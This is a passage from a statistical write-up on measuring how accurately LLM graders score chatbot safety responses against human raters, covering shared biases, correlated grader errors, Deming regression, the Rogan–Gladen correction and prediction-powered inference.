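The best way to spread the human ratings depends on how reliable the raters are. With 400 ratings and a reliability of 0.67, rating 200 responses twice gives a margin of about ±0.13, compared with ±0.16 for rating 80 responses five times. At a reliability of 0.20, five ratings per response is better, with a margin of ±0.43 compared with ±0.55 for two. An evaluator who doesn't know the reliability can first have two people rate a few dozen responses, then decide how many raters each remaining response needs.

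## Errors that model graders and people share

A second person's rating recovers the structural line only if that person's errors are unrelated to the first person's and to the grader's. The errors are related when everyone reacts to the same surface feature. For example, both people and an LLM may see a long, confident answer to a risky request as more dangerous than a short, hesitant one containing the same information. In the worked example, this kind of shared error barely changes the slope but makes the grader look considerably more accurate than it is.

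### One bias in both scores

Let b be the number of points that a response gains by being long and confident, or loses by being short and hesitant. It averages zero, has a variance of 0.6, is unrelated to T, and enters both scores:

h = T + b + e′

m = α + βT + b + u′

Here e′ and u′ are the errors that remain. The total error variances are the same as before. The human variance of 2 now consists of 0.6 from b and 1.4 from e′, and the model's 1.6 consists of 0.6 from b and 1.0 from u′. The scores therefore still have variances of 6 and 4.16, but both covariances rise:

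Cov(h, m) = 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 = 3.8

Cov(h₁, h₂) = 4 + 0.6 = 4.6

The two-rater slope is 3.8/4.6 = 0.83 instead of 0.80. It moves so little because b inflates the numerator and the denominator together. If the grader's score changes by k points for every point that b adds to a human score, the slope is

slope = (βσ_T² + kσ_b²) / (σ_T² + σ_b²)

where σ_b² is the variance of b. This is a weighted average of β and k.

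| The grader's reaction to long, confident answers | k | Two-rater slope |
|---|---|---|
| Underrates them | −1 | 0.57 |
| Ignores them | 0 | 0.70 |
| Overrates them in proportion to its compressed scale | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Overrates them as much as people do | 1 | 0.83 |
| Overrates them more than people do | 1.4 | 0.88 |

A bias that only people have does more damage to the slope than one the grader shares with them.

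Shared bias distorts the estimate of the grader's accuracy more. Evaluators often correct the correlation between model and human scores for noise by replacing each variance with the covariance between two ratings of the same kind. In the original example, two people's scores have a covariance of 4 and two gradings have a covariance of 3.76, so the corrected correlation is 3.2/√(4 × 3.76) = 0.83. This correctly estimates how the grader's scores would correlate with the true score T if its repeat noise were averaged away. With the shared bias, the same calculation gives 3.8/√(4.6 × 3.76) = 0.91, although the grader's real correlation with T is still 0.83. The estimate is too high because the calculation treats everything two people agree on as true score, including the shared bias b.

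The three-instrument formula is wrong in the same way. It gives a model error variance of 4.16 − 3.8²/4.6 = 1.02 instead of 1.6, and a human error variance of 1.4 instead of 2.

Shared bias matters more when the responses differ less in true score. In a set of borderline responses with a true-score variance of 1, the grader's real correlation with the true score would be 0.59, but the corrected correlation would be 0.82.

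The bias can also distort a comparison between AI systems. Suppose a developer retrains a chatbot to write longer, more confident answers, which raises the average of b by 1 point without changing the average of T. The mean model score rises by 1 point, and the evaluator divides by 0.83 and reports that harm has risen by 1.2 points. Human raters would also score the new responses about 1 point higher, which would seem to confirm the finding.

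Whether b is an error depends on how T is defined. If T is the average rating that a population would give, and the whole population overrates long answers, then b is part of T and 0.83 is the correct slope. The term b is an error only if the evaluator wants to measure something else, such as how much usable dangerous information a response contains.

More ratings of the same kind don't reveal errors that model graders and people share. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove a similar result for labels that are either right or wrong. Under conditions they identify, repeated checks can't distinguish a correct label from an incorrect one favored by a shared bias. A method that treats the checks as independent can then become arbitrarily confident in the wrong label.

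### When the Deming slope stays the same

Deming regression with one human rating per response is also fairly robust to shared error, and in one case it is completely unaffected. Let c be the covariance between the human and model errors, and let λ be the correct ratio of the total error variances. Dividing the earlier quadratic equation by the covariance of the scores gives

slope² − D × slope − λ = 0, where D = (s_mm − λs_hh)/s_hm

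In a large sample:

1. The error variances cancel in the numerator of D because σ_m² = λσ_h². This leaves s_mm − λs_hh = (β² − λ)σ_T².
2. The denominator is s_hm = βσ_T² + c, so D = (β² − λ)σ_T²/(βσ_T² + c).
3. If λ = β², D is zero whatever the value of c. The equation becomes slope² = β², and the solution with the right sign is β.

The condition λ = β² means that the human and model scores are equally reliable. If we plot the scores with each axis rescaled by the standard deviation of its errors, shared error stretches the cloud of points along the 45-degree diagonal. Under this condition, the structural line also lies at 45 degrees, so the stretching doesn't tilt the fitted line away from it.

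In other cases, positive shared error moves the slope towards √λ. In the worked example, λ is 0.8 and √λ is 0.89, so the Deming slope rises only from 0.80 to 0.81. The proof requires the ratio of the total error variances, including the shared part. Disagreements between people account for only 1.4 of the 2 points of human error variance, so the usual duplicate ratings don't provide that ratio.

### How much LLM graders' errors overlap

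Most of the evidence on shared error concerns errors that LLMs share with one another. Researchers usually compare several graders with trusted labels and calculate how strongly the graders' mistakes correlate across items. They then convert the average correlation into an equivalent number of independent graders, using the formula that Zhang and Martinez applied to repeated gradings.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 sentence pairs. Each model had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked graders which of two chatbot responses was better. Its main group was five small open-weight models, each used with two prompt styles.

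| Study | Graders | Mean error correlation | Equivalent independent graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small models with 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.51 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.41 |

Choosing models from different companies helped little. In Kohli's study, the average correlation was 0.39 between models from different families and about 0.44 between models from the same family. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average to 0.46. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and they disagreed with the human majority on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

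*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) shows that when graders fail in a consistent direction, adding more graders doesn't reduce the bias of their average. It replaces the average with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from all the graders' scores. The median tolerates failures by a minority of graders, but in the paper's panels the graders' failures had correlations between 0.45 and 0.53, so a majority may fail together.

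All these studies count a disagreement with the label as the grader's mistake, so when a label is wrong, every grader that answered correctly appears to have made the same error. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by reversing 10% of the labels at random, and the average correlation among the small models rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. This result is reassuring for the small models but not for the three frontier models.

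The small models were right only 63% of the time, so wrong labels added few apparent shared errors. The frontier models matched the labels on about 92% of pairs. If 5% of the labels were wrong and three graders were each right 97% of the time, with independent errors, each grader would match the labels on 92% of pairs. Their apparent errors would correlate at 0.59, slightly more than the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found. I don't know what share of the labels is wrong, but a small share would be enough to explain the whole result.

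Kohli's findings are harder to explain this way. On the 179 items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones. On a separate test of preferences between responses, whose labels didn't come from a vote, they were equivalent to 1.99. LLM graders probably share many errors, though exactly how many is uncertain.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared LLM graders with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. When Jev was confident and wrong, the LLM graders gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% that would occur if their errors were independent. Rao and Callison-Burch had expected the two kinds of grader to err in different places.

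Rao and Callison-Burch found that the automated graders agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven of their sets of graded ratings. They point out that noisy labels or an offset shared by the graders could cause this pattern. Jev and all the LLM graders scored lower than people on six of the seven sets, and an offset like that would change the intercept α but not the slope.

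### What agreement can show

Two graders' scores can correlate without shared errors, since two perfect graders would correlate at 1. Comparing three kinds of agreement is more informative. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had five LLMs and three people rate 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The first three columns of figures below are average correlations between pairs of raters.

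| Quality rated | Two LLMs | Two people | An LLM and a person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.67 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.83 |

I calculated the ratio by dividing the third correlation by the square root of the product of the first two. It would be about 1 if all the raters measured the same T with independent errors. The low ratios mean that the LLMs share something that people lack, that people share something that the LLMs lack, or both. The ratio is closest to 1 for task quality, the only one of the three with verifiable answers.

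However, the test can't detect errors that people and LLMs share, because these errors raise all three correlations. A ratio of 1 is therefore no evidence that shared errors are absent. Studies that treat human labels as correct also miss these errors, because they mark a model as right when it makes the same mistake as people.

### Biases that people and models have in common

There is much less evidence on errors that people and models share. Researchers usually measure how a model's preferences differ from people's, which doesn't detect a preference that both have to the same degree.

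Response length illustrates the difficulty. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* examined 47 features of responses, including length, tone and formatting, using two sets of human ratings. After allowing for the other features, all six LLM graders gave longer responses lower scores than people did. Earlier work had concluded that LLM graders favour long answers. Both findings can be true, because a grader may reward length more than the response's quality justifies and still reward it less than people do. In the example's terms, k would be positive but smaller than people's reaction would predict.

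The same study found that people rewarded creative and engaging responses more than the graders did, while the graders preferred bold text. It found no significant differences between people and graders on technical questions, though splitting the data left a smaller sample. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which LLM graders favoured confident responses even when the responses were wrong. That finding covers only LLM graders, so it doesn't show that people made the same errors on the same responses.

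People don't always reward length. In the summarisation data described below, the correlation between one group's ratings and summary length was between −0.01 and 0.09, although the LLM grader's scores did correlate with length. The variance of 0.6 in the worked example is therefore an illustration, not an estimate of how much error people and models usually share.

### Two reliable panels that measure different things

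People in the same group can also share errors or standards. This is visible in SummEval, a collection of 1,600 computer-written news summaries, because two separate panels, one of three experts and one of five crowdworkers, scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared both panels with an LLM grader, Qwen2.5-32B.

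| Quality | Reliability of expert average | Reliability of crowd average | Experts with crowd | LLM with experts | LLM with crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Consistency | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Fluency | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.07 |

Each panel's average was reliable, but the two averages were almost unrelated. One crowdworker's scores correlated at over 0.6 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random.

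For coherence, correcting for noise in the human averages raises the grader's correlation with the experts to 0.64 and leaves its correlation with the crowd at 0.03. An evaluator with only one of these panels would call the grader fairly good or useless depending on the panel, and would have no warning from the reliability figures, which are equally good for both. A two-rater slope has the same problem, since it treats whatever the two raters have in common as T.

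A better grader would not have agreed much more with the crowd. Narayanan tested six models from one family, the largest with 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

Narayanan suggests checking whether a panel's ratings vary with what the evaluator wants to compare. The 16 summarising systems accounted for 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowd's, no more than chance would produce. The crowd's ratings varied with the news article instead. A panel can pass this check and still be unsuitable.

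The study doesn't establish which panel was right or why they differed. In the second of two rating rounds, the experts could also see one another's first scores, so their errors were probably not independent and their reliability may be overstated. An evaluator can still use this approach by having a second kind of rater, such as safety specialists, score part of the calibration set. A low correlation between the two groups' averages, after correcting for noise, would show that the groups measure different things, though a high correlation wouldn't rule out a bias they share.

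### Modelling known biases

If the evaluator suspects a particular bias, one option is to add the feature to the statistical model as a covariate, as *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* does. Applied to the worked example, this means rewriting the equation for m:

m = α + 0.8T + b + u′ = α + 0.8(T + b) + 0.2b + u′

T + b is the score that people agree on. The covariate model would recover the correct β of 0.8, but it would estimate the grader's length bias as 0.2, a fifth of its real size. Scores adjusted this way still contain people's bias.

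The UK AI Security Institute's framework lets length affect each grader, human or LLM, differently. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a fictional researcher who compares pairs of responses. In the model, the log-odds of choosing the first response depend on which AI systems wrote the pair, the grader's general tendency to choose the first one, and the difference in length multiplied by that grader's own coefficient. If the coefficients for the person and the LLM are both positive, both tend to choose longer responses.

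This shows a shared reaction to length, but not whether the reaction is a mistake. Longer answers to risky requests may contain more dangerous detail. If they do, removing the effect of length from both sets of scores also removes some of the true score. Dubois and colleagues use simulated data throughout and suggest treating human scores as a form of ground truth, so their examples don't test this. The effect of any feature left out of the adjustment, such as confidence, also stays in the errors.

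### Edits that leave the true score unchanged

An experiment can separate the effect of length from the effect of content. The evaluator writes a longer version of a response with the same dangerous information, then has people and the grader score both versions. Both versions have the same true score T, so T cancels when the evaluator subtracts the original's score from the longer version's. The average change across responses estimates the length bias, separately for people and for the grader.

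In the worked example, suppose the edit raises b by one standard deviation, or 0.77 points. Both the human and the model scores should rise by 0.77 on average. If different people score the two versions of 100 responses, the average human change has a standard error of about √(2 × 1.4/100) = 0.17, ignoring differences in strictness, so the bias would be easy to detect. Using different people ensures that no one remembers the first version.

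The research organisation RAND released a tool that makes such edits automatically. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the tool on four LLM graders and four benchmarks, three of them about safety. Some edits, such as extra blank lines, a paraphrase, or a longer or shorter version, should not affect the score, while others should reverse the verdict.

No grader passed every test. In the results from three of the four benchmarks, binary safety verdicts were generally more stable than 1-to-6 scores for student essays. One grader kept the expected essay score for only 40% of the paraphrases. Layout changes often caused more trouble than wording changes. In one safety test, the researchers altered records of an AI agent's work to violate the rubric. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the expected verdict on 11 of 16, and the other three graders on 14 of 16.

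These samples are too small to rank the graders. The 95% interval for 11 out of 16 is 44% to 86%, and the other benchmarks had only 10 items per test. People didn't score the original and edited versions, so the results can't show which biases people share.

The edits may also fail. In that agent test, people had to correct 14 of the 16 altered records. For harm ratings, an expanded answer might add a useful detail, and a paraphrase might make an instruction clearer. A second LLM can check for such changes, but it may miss the same things as the grader, so people with relevant expertise should check at least a sample.

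### Responses with a known score

In a stronger test, the evaluator writes responses whose correct scores are known in advance. Zhu built 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and each answer contained a random selection of them. In place of a missing claim, the answer usually had a sentence of similar length on the same topic. Determining the correct verdicts therefore required no human rater.

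As described earlier, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and wrongly rejected 0.1% of those present. These rates also imply a structural line. If T is the number of claims in an answer and the error rates don't depend on T, the expected model score is

0.999T + 0.104(10 − T) = 1.04 + 0.895T

The grader scores about one point too high at the bottom of the scale and compresses the scale by about a tenth. For an average answer, which contained 5.45 claims, the line predicts a score 0.47 too high, close to the 0.46 that Zhu found. Because T is known exactly, an ordinary regression of m on T would give the right slope, and the scatter around it would include all the persistent error.

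Zhu's study also shows that persistent errors can look like real quality. KR-20, which measures how consistently the ten checklist verdicts rank the answers, was 0.522 for the grader's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. If the grader had made the same number of errors at random, KR-20 would have fallen to about 0.470. The grader's errors clustered within questions and answers, which raised KR-20 and concealed the loss of accuracy.

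If people rate the same known-score responses as the grader, the evaluator can check for shared errors by correlating each person's error, h − T, with the grader's distance from its own line. Zhu couldn't do this because it had no human ratings. In the worked example, the correlation is 0.6/√(2 × 1.6) = 0.34. With 100 known-score responses, the 95% interval would be about 0.15 to 0.50.

The main limitation is that constructed responses may not cause the same grading errors as real ones. A science answer either contains a claim or doesn't, whereas the harm of a chatbot response may depend on context and values. An evaluator could write answers to risky requests with a known number of the necessary steps, but that count would measure only one aspect of harm.

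### Sensitivity to the assumed correlations

When none of these tests is available, the evaluator can calculate the slope under several assumptions. Suppose the evaluator observes the covariances from the biased example, 4.6 between two people and 3.8 between a person and the grader. Let a be the part of the first that comes from shared human error, and c the part of the second that comes from error shared with the grader. Then

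β = (3.8 − c) / (4.6 − a)

The table converts a and c into correlations between errors, keeping the variances of the scores at 6 and 4.16.

| Correlation between two people's errors | Slope if person–grader error correlation is 0 | Slope if it is 0.2 | Slope if it is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

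The correct correlations are 0.30 and 0.34, which give a slope of 0.80. The evaluator can rule out a slope of 1.04, because it would require a model error variance of 0.22, and the repeat noise alone is 0.4. The remaining slopes range from 0.68 to 0.96, all below 1, so the grader appears to compress the scale. That would change only if a exceeded c by at least 0.8.

When each response has one human rating, the evaluator can allow for an assumed error correlation ρ in Deming regression. The factor λ + β² in the derivation becomes λ − 2ρβ√λ + β², and the rest of the minimisation is the same.

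The assumed range should come from data in which people and graders rated similar responses. The correlations of 0.21 to 0.56 reported above are between LLMs, so they are a poor guide to how often an LLM shares a person's errors. Even the known-score test with 100 responses leaves a wide range. If the correlation between people's errors is 0.3, its interval of 0.15 to 0.50 gives slopes from 0.90 to 0.68.

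When the two error correlations are equal, their effects on the slope nearly cancel. As both rise from 0 to 0.4, the estimated slope stays between 0.82 and 0.83, but the grader's estimated correlation with T, with repeat noise removed, falls from 0.91 to 0.81.

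## Pass/fail labels and short rating scales

Many safety evaluations record only whether a response is harmful, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Deming regression doesn't suit these labels, because their errors depend on the true value. A harmful response has a true value of 1, so a mistake can only lower its label to 0, and a mistake about a harmless response can only raise its label to 1.

### Why the errors depend on the truth

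Suppose 200 of 1,000 responses are truly harmful. People correctly flag 90% of the harmful responses and correctly pass 90% of the harmless ones. They therefore miss 20 harmful responses, each an error of −1, and wrongly flag 80 harmless ones, each an error of +1. The average human error is −0.10 for harmful responses and +0.10 for harmless ones, whereas the measurement model assumes an average of zero at every true score. *Causal Inference with a Hidden Treatment* (2024) points out that a yes/no variable can meet this assumption only if it contains no errors at all. *Inference on Local Average Treatment Effects for Misclassified Treatment* (2018) derives the covariance between the error and the truth:

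Cov(e, T) = −(miss rate + false-alarm rate) × share harmful × share harmless

This is −0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = −0.032 here, and it is negative whenever there are any errors.

Suppose the LLM grader flags 90% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless ones. From harmless to harmful responses, the average human label rises by 0.80 (from 0.10 to 0.90) and the average model label rises by 0.85. If the evaluator knows how much each set of labels varies around those averages, the Deming slope is 0.85/0.80 = 1.06. This shows that the grader separates the two groups slightly better than people do, but even with that knowledge, the slope doesn't show how often either is wrong. If 20% of responses are harmful, the grader flags 22% and people flag 26%, and the Deming line converts the grader's 22% into 26% rather than the true 20%.

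If T is the share of a population that would call a response harmful, T can take any value from 0 to 1, one person's error averages zero, and 26% is the right answer. Deming regression is then more suitable, although the error variance is largest for responses that divide people evenly. The rest of this example instead assumes that each response has a correct verdict, such as the one an expert panel would reach after careful review.

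### Ratings from 1 to 5

Short scales have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose raters using a 1-to-5 scale give the correct score 60% of the time and otherwise miss by one point, equally often in each direction. At the ends of the scale, the misses that would fall outside it become correct scores. A response that deserves a 1 then gets 1.2 on average, and one that deserves a 5 gets 4.8. The error variance is 0.16 at the ends and 0.4 in the middle.

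How much this matters depends on how many responses sit at an end. Take a perfect grader, whose structural slope is 1, and calibrate it using two such raters per response:

| Share of responses deserving 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Two-rater slope |
|---|---|
| 5%, 25%, 40%, 25%, 5% | 1.04 |
| 60%, 15%, 10%, 10%, 5% | 1.09 |

In the second row, the ends of the scale compress the human scores, so the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the grader stretches the scale by 9%. Scores are likely to be distributed roughly this way when a chatbot refuses most dangerous requests.

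Rhemtulla, Brosseau-Liard and Savalei (2012), in *When Can Categorical Variables Be Treated as Continuous?*, tested the usual practice of treating ratings as ordinary numbers. They simulated ratings with two to seven categories and several patterns of cut-off points between them, then applied factor analysis, which estimates how strongly several measurements reflect a hidden quantity. With fewer than five categories, they recommend methods designed for categorical data. With five or more, treating the ratings as continuous is acceptable if the sample is small and the cut-offs are roughly symmetric. With six or seven, the two approaches often gave similar results.

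The simulations did not test Deming regression, but the advice is a reasonable guide because the method's measurement model is a small factor model. An evaluator can treat 1-to-5 harm scores as continuous when they spread over most of the scale. If more than half are 1s, it is safer to estimate how often the grader gives each score to responses with a given true score, or to turn the scale into a yes/no question at the threshold that matters.

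### Sensitivity, specificity and the Rogan–Gladen correction

For yes/no labels, two error rates replace the slope and the error variance:

- **Sensitivity (q₁)** is the share of truly harmful responses that the grader flags.
- **Specificity (q₀)** is the share of truly harmless responses that the grader passes.

If θ is the true harm rate, the share of responses that the grader flags is

p = (1 − q₀) + (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ

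This is a structural line for the whole test set, with intercept 1 − q₀ and slope q₀ + q₁ − 1. Solving it for θ gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With the grader's true rates, this gives (0.22 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.17/0.85 = 20%.

The correction matters most when harm is rare. If only 1% of responses were harmful, the same grader would flag 5.9%, and most of those would be false alarms. At a harm rate of one third, false alarms and missed harms cancel out, and above that the grader flags too few responses. The raw rate also understates changes. If a developer cut the true harm rate from 20% to 10%, the share flagged would fall by only 8.5 points.

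In practice, the evaluator estimates sensitivity and specificity by comparing the grader with human labels. If the human and model errors are independent given the truth, the 1,000 responses divide as follows:

| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person flags | 166 | 94 | 260 |
| Person passes | 54 | 686 | 740 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Of the 166 responses that both the grader and the human raters flag, 162 are truly harmful (200 × 0.9 × 0.9) and 4 are harmless (800 × 0.1 × 0.05). Measured against the human labels, the grader's sensitivity is 166/260 = 0.64 and its specificity is 686/740 = 0.93, although the true values are 0.90 and 0.95. The grader appears to miss more than a third of harmful responses because 76 of the 94 responses counted as misses are harmless ones that people wrongly flagged.

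Putting these apparent rates into the correction gives

(0.220 + 0.927 − 1) / (0.927 + 0.638 − 1) = 26%

The correction recovered the share that people would flag. The uncorrected 22% just happened to be closer to the truth in this case.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses the same approach for graders. Lee, Zeng and colleagues substitute estimated error rates into the formula and give a confidence interval based on

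variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where n is the number of responses with only a model label, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers that people labelled harmless and harmful. More model labels shrink only the first term. The denominator is the square of the slope, so a grader that barely separates the two groups makes the interval very wide.

The method extends to rating scales by replacing the two error rates with a table of how often the grader gives each score for each true score. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 items on a six-point scale, with a grader biased towards the middle scores. It put 312 items in the fourth category, where 250 belonged, and the corrected estimate averaged 265. But a six-point table contains 30 separate probabilities, and the corrected counts varied much more between simulations than the raw ones. When some scores are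 rare, Lee and colleagues suggest merging categories or assuming that large mistakes don't happen.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference doesn't estimate the grader's error rates at all. It starts with the average human label in the calibration set and uses the model labels to adjust for chance differences between that set and the remaining responses:

estimate = average human label + w × (average model label on the rest − average model label in the calibration set)

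Suppose people flag 28% of the calibration set, while the grader flags 25% of it and 22% of the rest. The calibration set probably happens to be a little more harmful than the rest. The basic version, with w = 1, gives an estimate of 28 + (22 − 25) = 25%.

If the evaluator chose the calibration set at random, the two model averages have the same expected value, so the adjustment is zero on average. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed w, even with a biased grader. The best w depends on how closely the model labels track the human ones, and would be near zero for a useless grader. In the example it is about 0.61, which gives an estimate of 26.2%.

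The strongest argument for this method is that it needs few assumptions about the grader. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method that decides during the evaluation which responses to send to people. Its simulations raised the correlation between the graders' errors from about 0.16 to 0.82 and, in another test, reversed every grader's response to the underlying signal on about 8% of items. The intervals remained valid because their validity came from choosing the human audits at random, so bad graders only make such methods less efficient.

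The guarantee covers what people would have said if they had labelled every response. That is the right target if a company's policy is to act on its reviewers' decisions. Lee and colleagues explicitly treat the human labels as the truth, assuming that people agree or that a fixed procedure resolves their disagreements. If the target is something other than the human labels, such as whether a response would really help someone make a weapon, the interval can be narrow but centred on the wrong value.

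With 5,000 responses in the example, 200 of them labelled by people, the approximate margins are:

| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 26% | ±6.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 26% | ±8.4 points |
| Prediction-powered, w = 1 | 26% | ±5.4 points |
| Prediction-powered, best w | 26% | ±4.9 points |

### Which approach is more precise

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (January 2026) proves that, in large samples, basic prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for any grader that is better than chance but imperfect. For yes/no labels, the best w gives the highest precision any standard method can reach. Fitting the grader's error rates and the harm rate together by maximum likelihood gives the same precision and also provides estimates of the error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026)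 uses a constrained version of this maximum-likelihood fit.

The comparison also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbot responses. The graders were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and each test used human labels for a random 10% of 414 to 494 comparisons. Over 1,000 random splits, the average widths of the 90% intervals for the win rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

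- 0.27 to 0.30 for prediction-powered inference with the best w
- 0.35 to 0.44 for the basic version
- 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen

Rogan–Gladen did so badly because these graders were weak, with sensitivity and specificity that summed to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is chance and 2 is perfect. The graders may not have helped the other methods either, since a standard 90% interval from the 41 to 49 human labels alone would be only about 0.23 to 0.26 wide.

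Other results suggest that a grader has to be very accurate before calibrating it saves human labels. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, Lee and colleagues' formula implies that Rogan–Gladen can't improve on human labels alone unless both exceed about 0.85. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, eight models checked one another's multiple-choice answers, and only 6 of the 56 pairings would have saved human labels, even under ideal conditions.

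### When the harm rate changes

Lee and colleagues defend Rogan–Gladen because evaluators often collect a calibration set once and reuse it. If the harm rate changes but the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, Rogan–Gladen still works, while prediction-powered inference becomes biased. In their simulations, the calibration set's true rate varied from 25% to 75% while the test set's stayed at 50%, and only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased.

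Their argument depends on correct human labels. Suppose the evaluator calibrates on a set in which half the responses are truly harmful, then evaluates the population with a harm rate of 20%. In large samples, the estimates would be:

| Human labels in the calibration set | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 20% | 24.5% |
| Sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 | 12.5% | 24.5% |

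Rogan–Gladen gives exactly the right answer when the labels are correct, but with noisy labels it estimates 12.5%, far below both the true rate and the 26% that people would flag. The grader's apparent sensitivity, measured against people's labels, is 0.82 in the calibration set but would be 0.64 in the population. The grader is the same in both, but a larger share of people's flags are false alarms when harm is rarer.

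An evaluator with noisy human labels should therefore draw a new random calibration set when the harm rate may have changed. The evaluator can oversample suspicious responses if they know each response's chance of selection and weight the labels accordingly.

### Correcting for human errors

If the evaluator knows the raters' own sensitivity and specificity, the Rogan–Gladen formula also works on the human labels. People flag 26% of responses, so

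θ = (0.26 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.16/0.80 = 20%

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* shows how to correct the grader's error rates as well. Let x be the share of all responses that are harmful and flagged by the grader, and y the share that are harmless and flagged by it. People flag 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, so

0.9x + 0.1y = 0.166 (person and grader both flag)

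0.1x + 0.9y = 0.054 (only the grader flags)

The solution is x = 0.18 and y = 0.04. Dividing these by the shares of harmful and harmless responses gives a sensitivity of 0.18/0.20 = 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.04/0.80 = 0.05, which are the true values.

The equations assume that the grader's verdict is unrelated to the person's once we know the truth. Shared errors break this assumption. Suppose the two verdicts have a covariance of 0.02 among harmful responses (a correlation of 0.22) and also among harmless ones (a correlation of 0.31). The share of responses flagged by both would then be 18.6% instead of 16.6%, and the corrected sensitivity would be 1.03, which is impossible. A slightly smaller covariance would produce a believable but wrong estimate.

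Medical researchers have the same problem when they judge a new test against an imperfect one. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) used simulations to test an equivalent correction by Staquet and colleagues. The correction was accurate when the two tests' errors were independent and failed when their covariance was not close to zero. In one real data set, it raised the estimated sensitivity of a cell test for precancerous changes from 0.65 to 0.89, because the biopsy used as the standard had a specificity of 0.91. The biopsy wrongly flagged some patients without the condition, so the cell test appeared to miss cases when it correctly cleared those patients.

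Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also found that the correction can give impossible values when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients have the condition. The correction for the harm rate has a similar problem when harm is rare. If the true rate is 2%, an estimate based on 200 human labels from the example's raters would be negative about a fifth of the time.

The human error rates are often the hardest to estimate. If the evaluator assumed a human sensitivity and specificity of 0.85, the corrected harm rate in the example would be 16%, and at 0.95 it would be 23%. The evaluator can't tell which assumption is right from a single noisy label per response.

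Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, avoid assuming particular error rates by having an expert adjudicate some of the human-labelled responses:

1. Ordinary raters label a random sample, and the expert gives a final verdict on a random part of it.
2. A statistical model uses the raters' labels and the grader's score to predict the expert's verdict.
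3. The method corrects the predictions by their average error on the responses that the expert did review.
4. It uses the corrected predictions in place of the human labels in a calculation like prediction-powered inference.

The method allows the raters' errors to be correlated with one another and with the grader's, because it uses their labels only as evidence about the expert's verdict. When those labels were informative, the method's typical error was 10% to 17% smaller than with the expert's verdicts alone. Its target is still the expert's verdict, so it doesn't correct the expert's mistakes.

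The expert can concentrate on responses where the raters disagree but must also review some where they agree, because both raters may be wrong. In the example, a person and the grader agree on the wrong verdict for only 6 of 1,000 responses, but there would be more if they tended to make the same errors.

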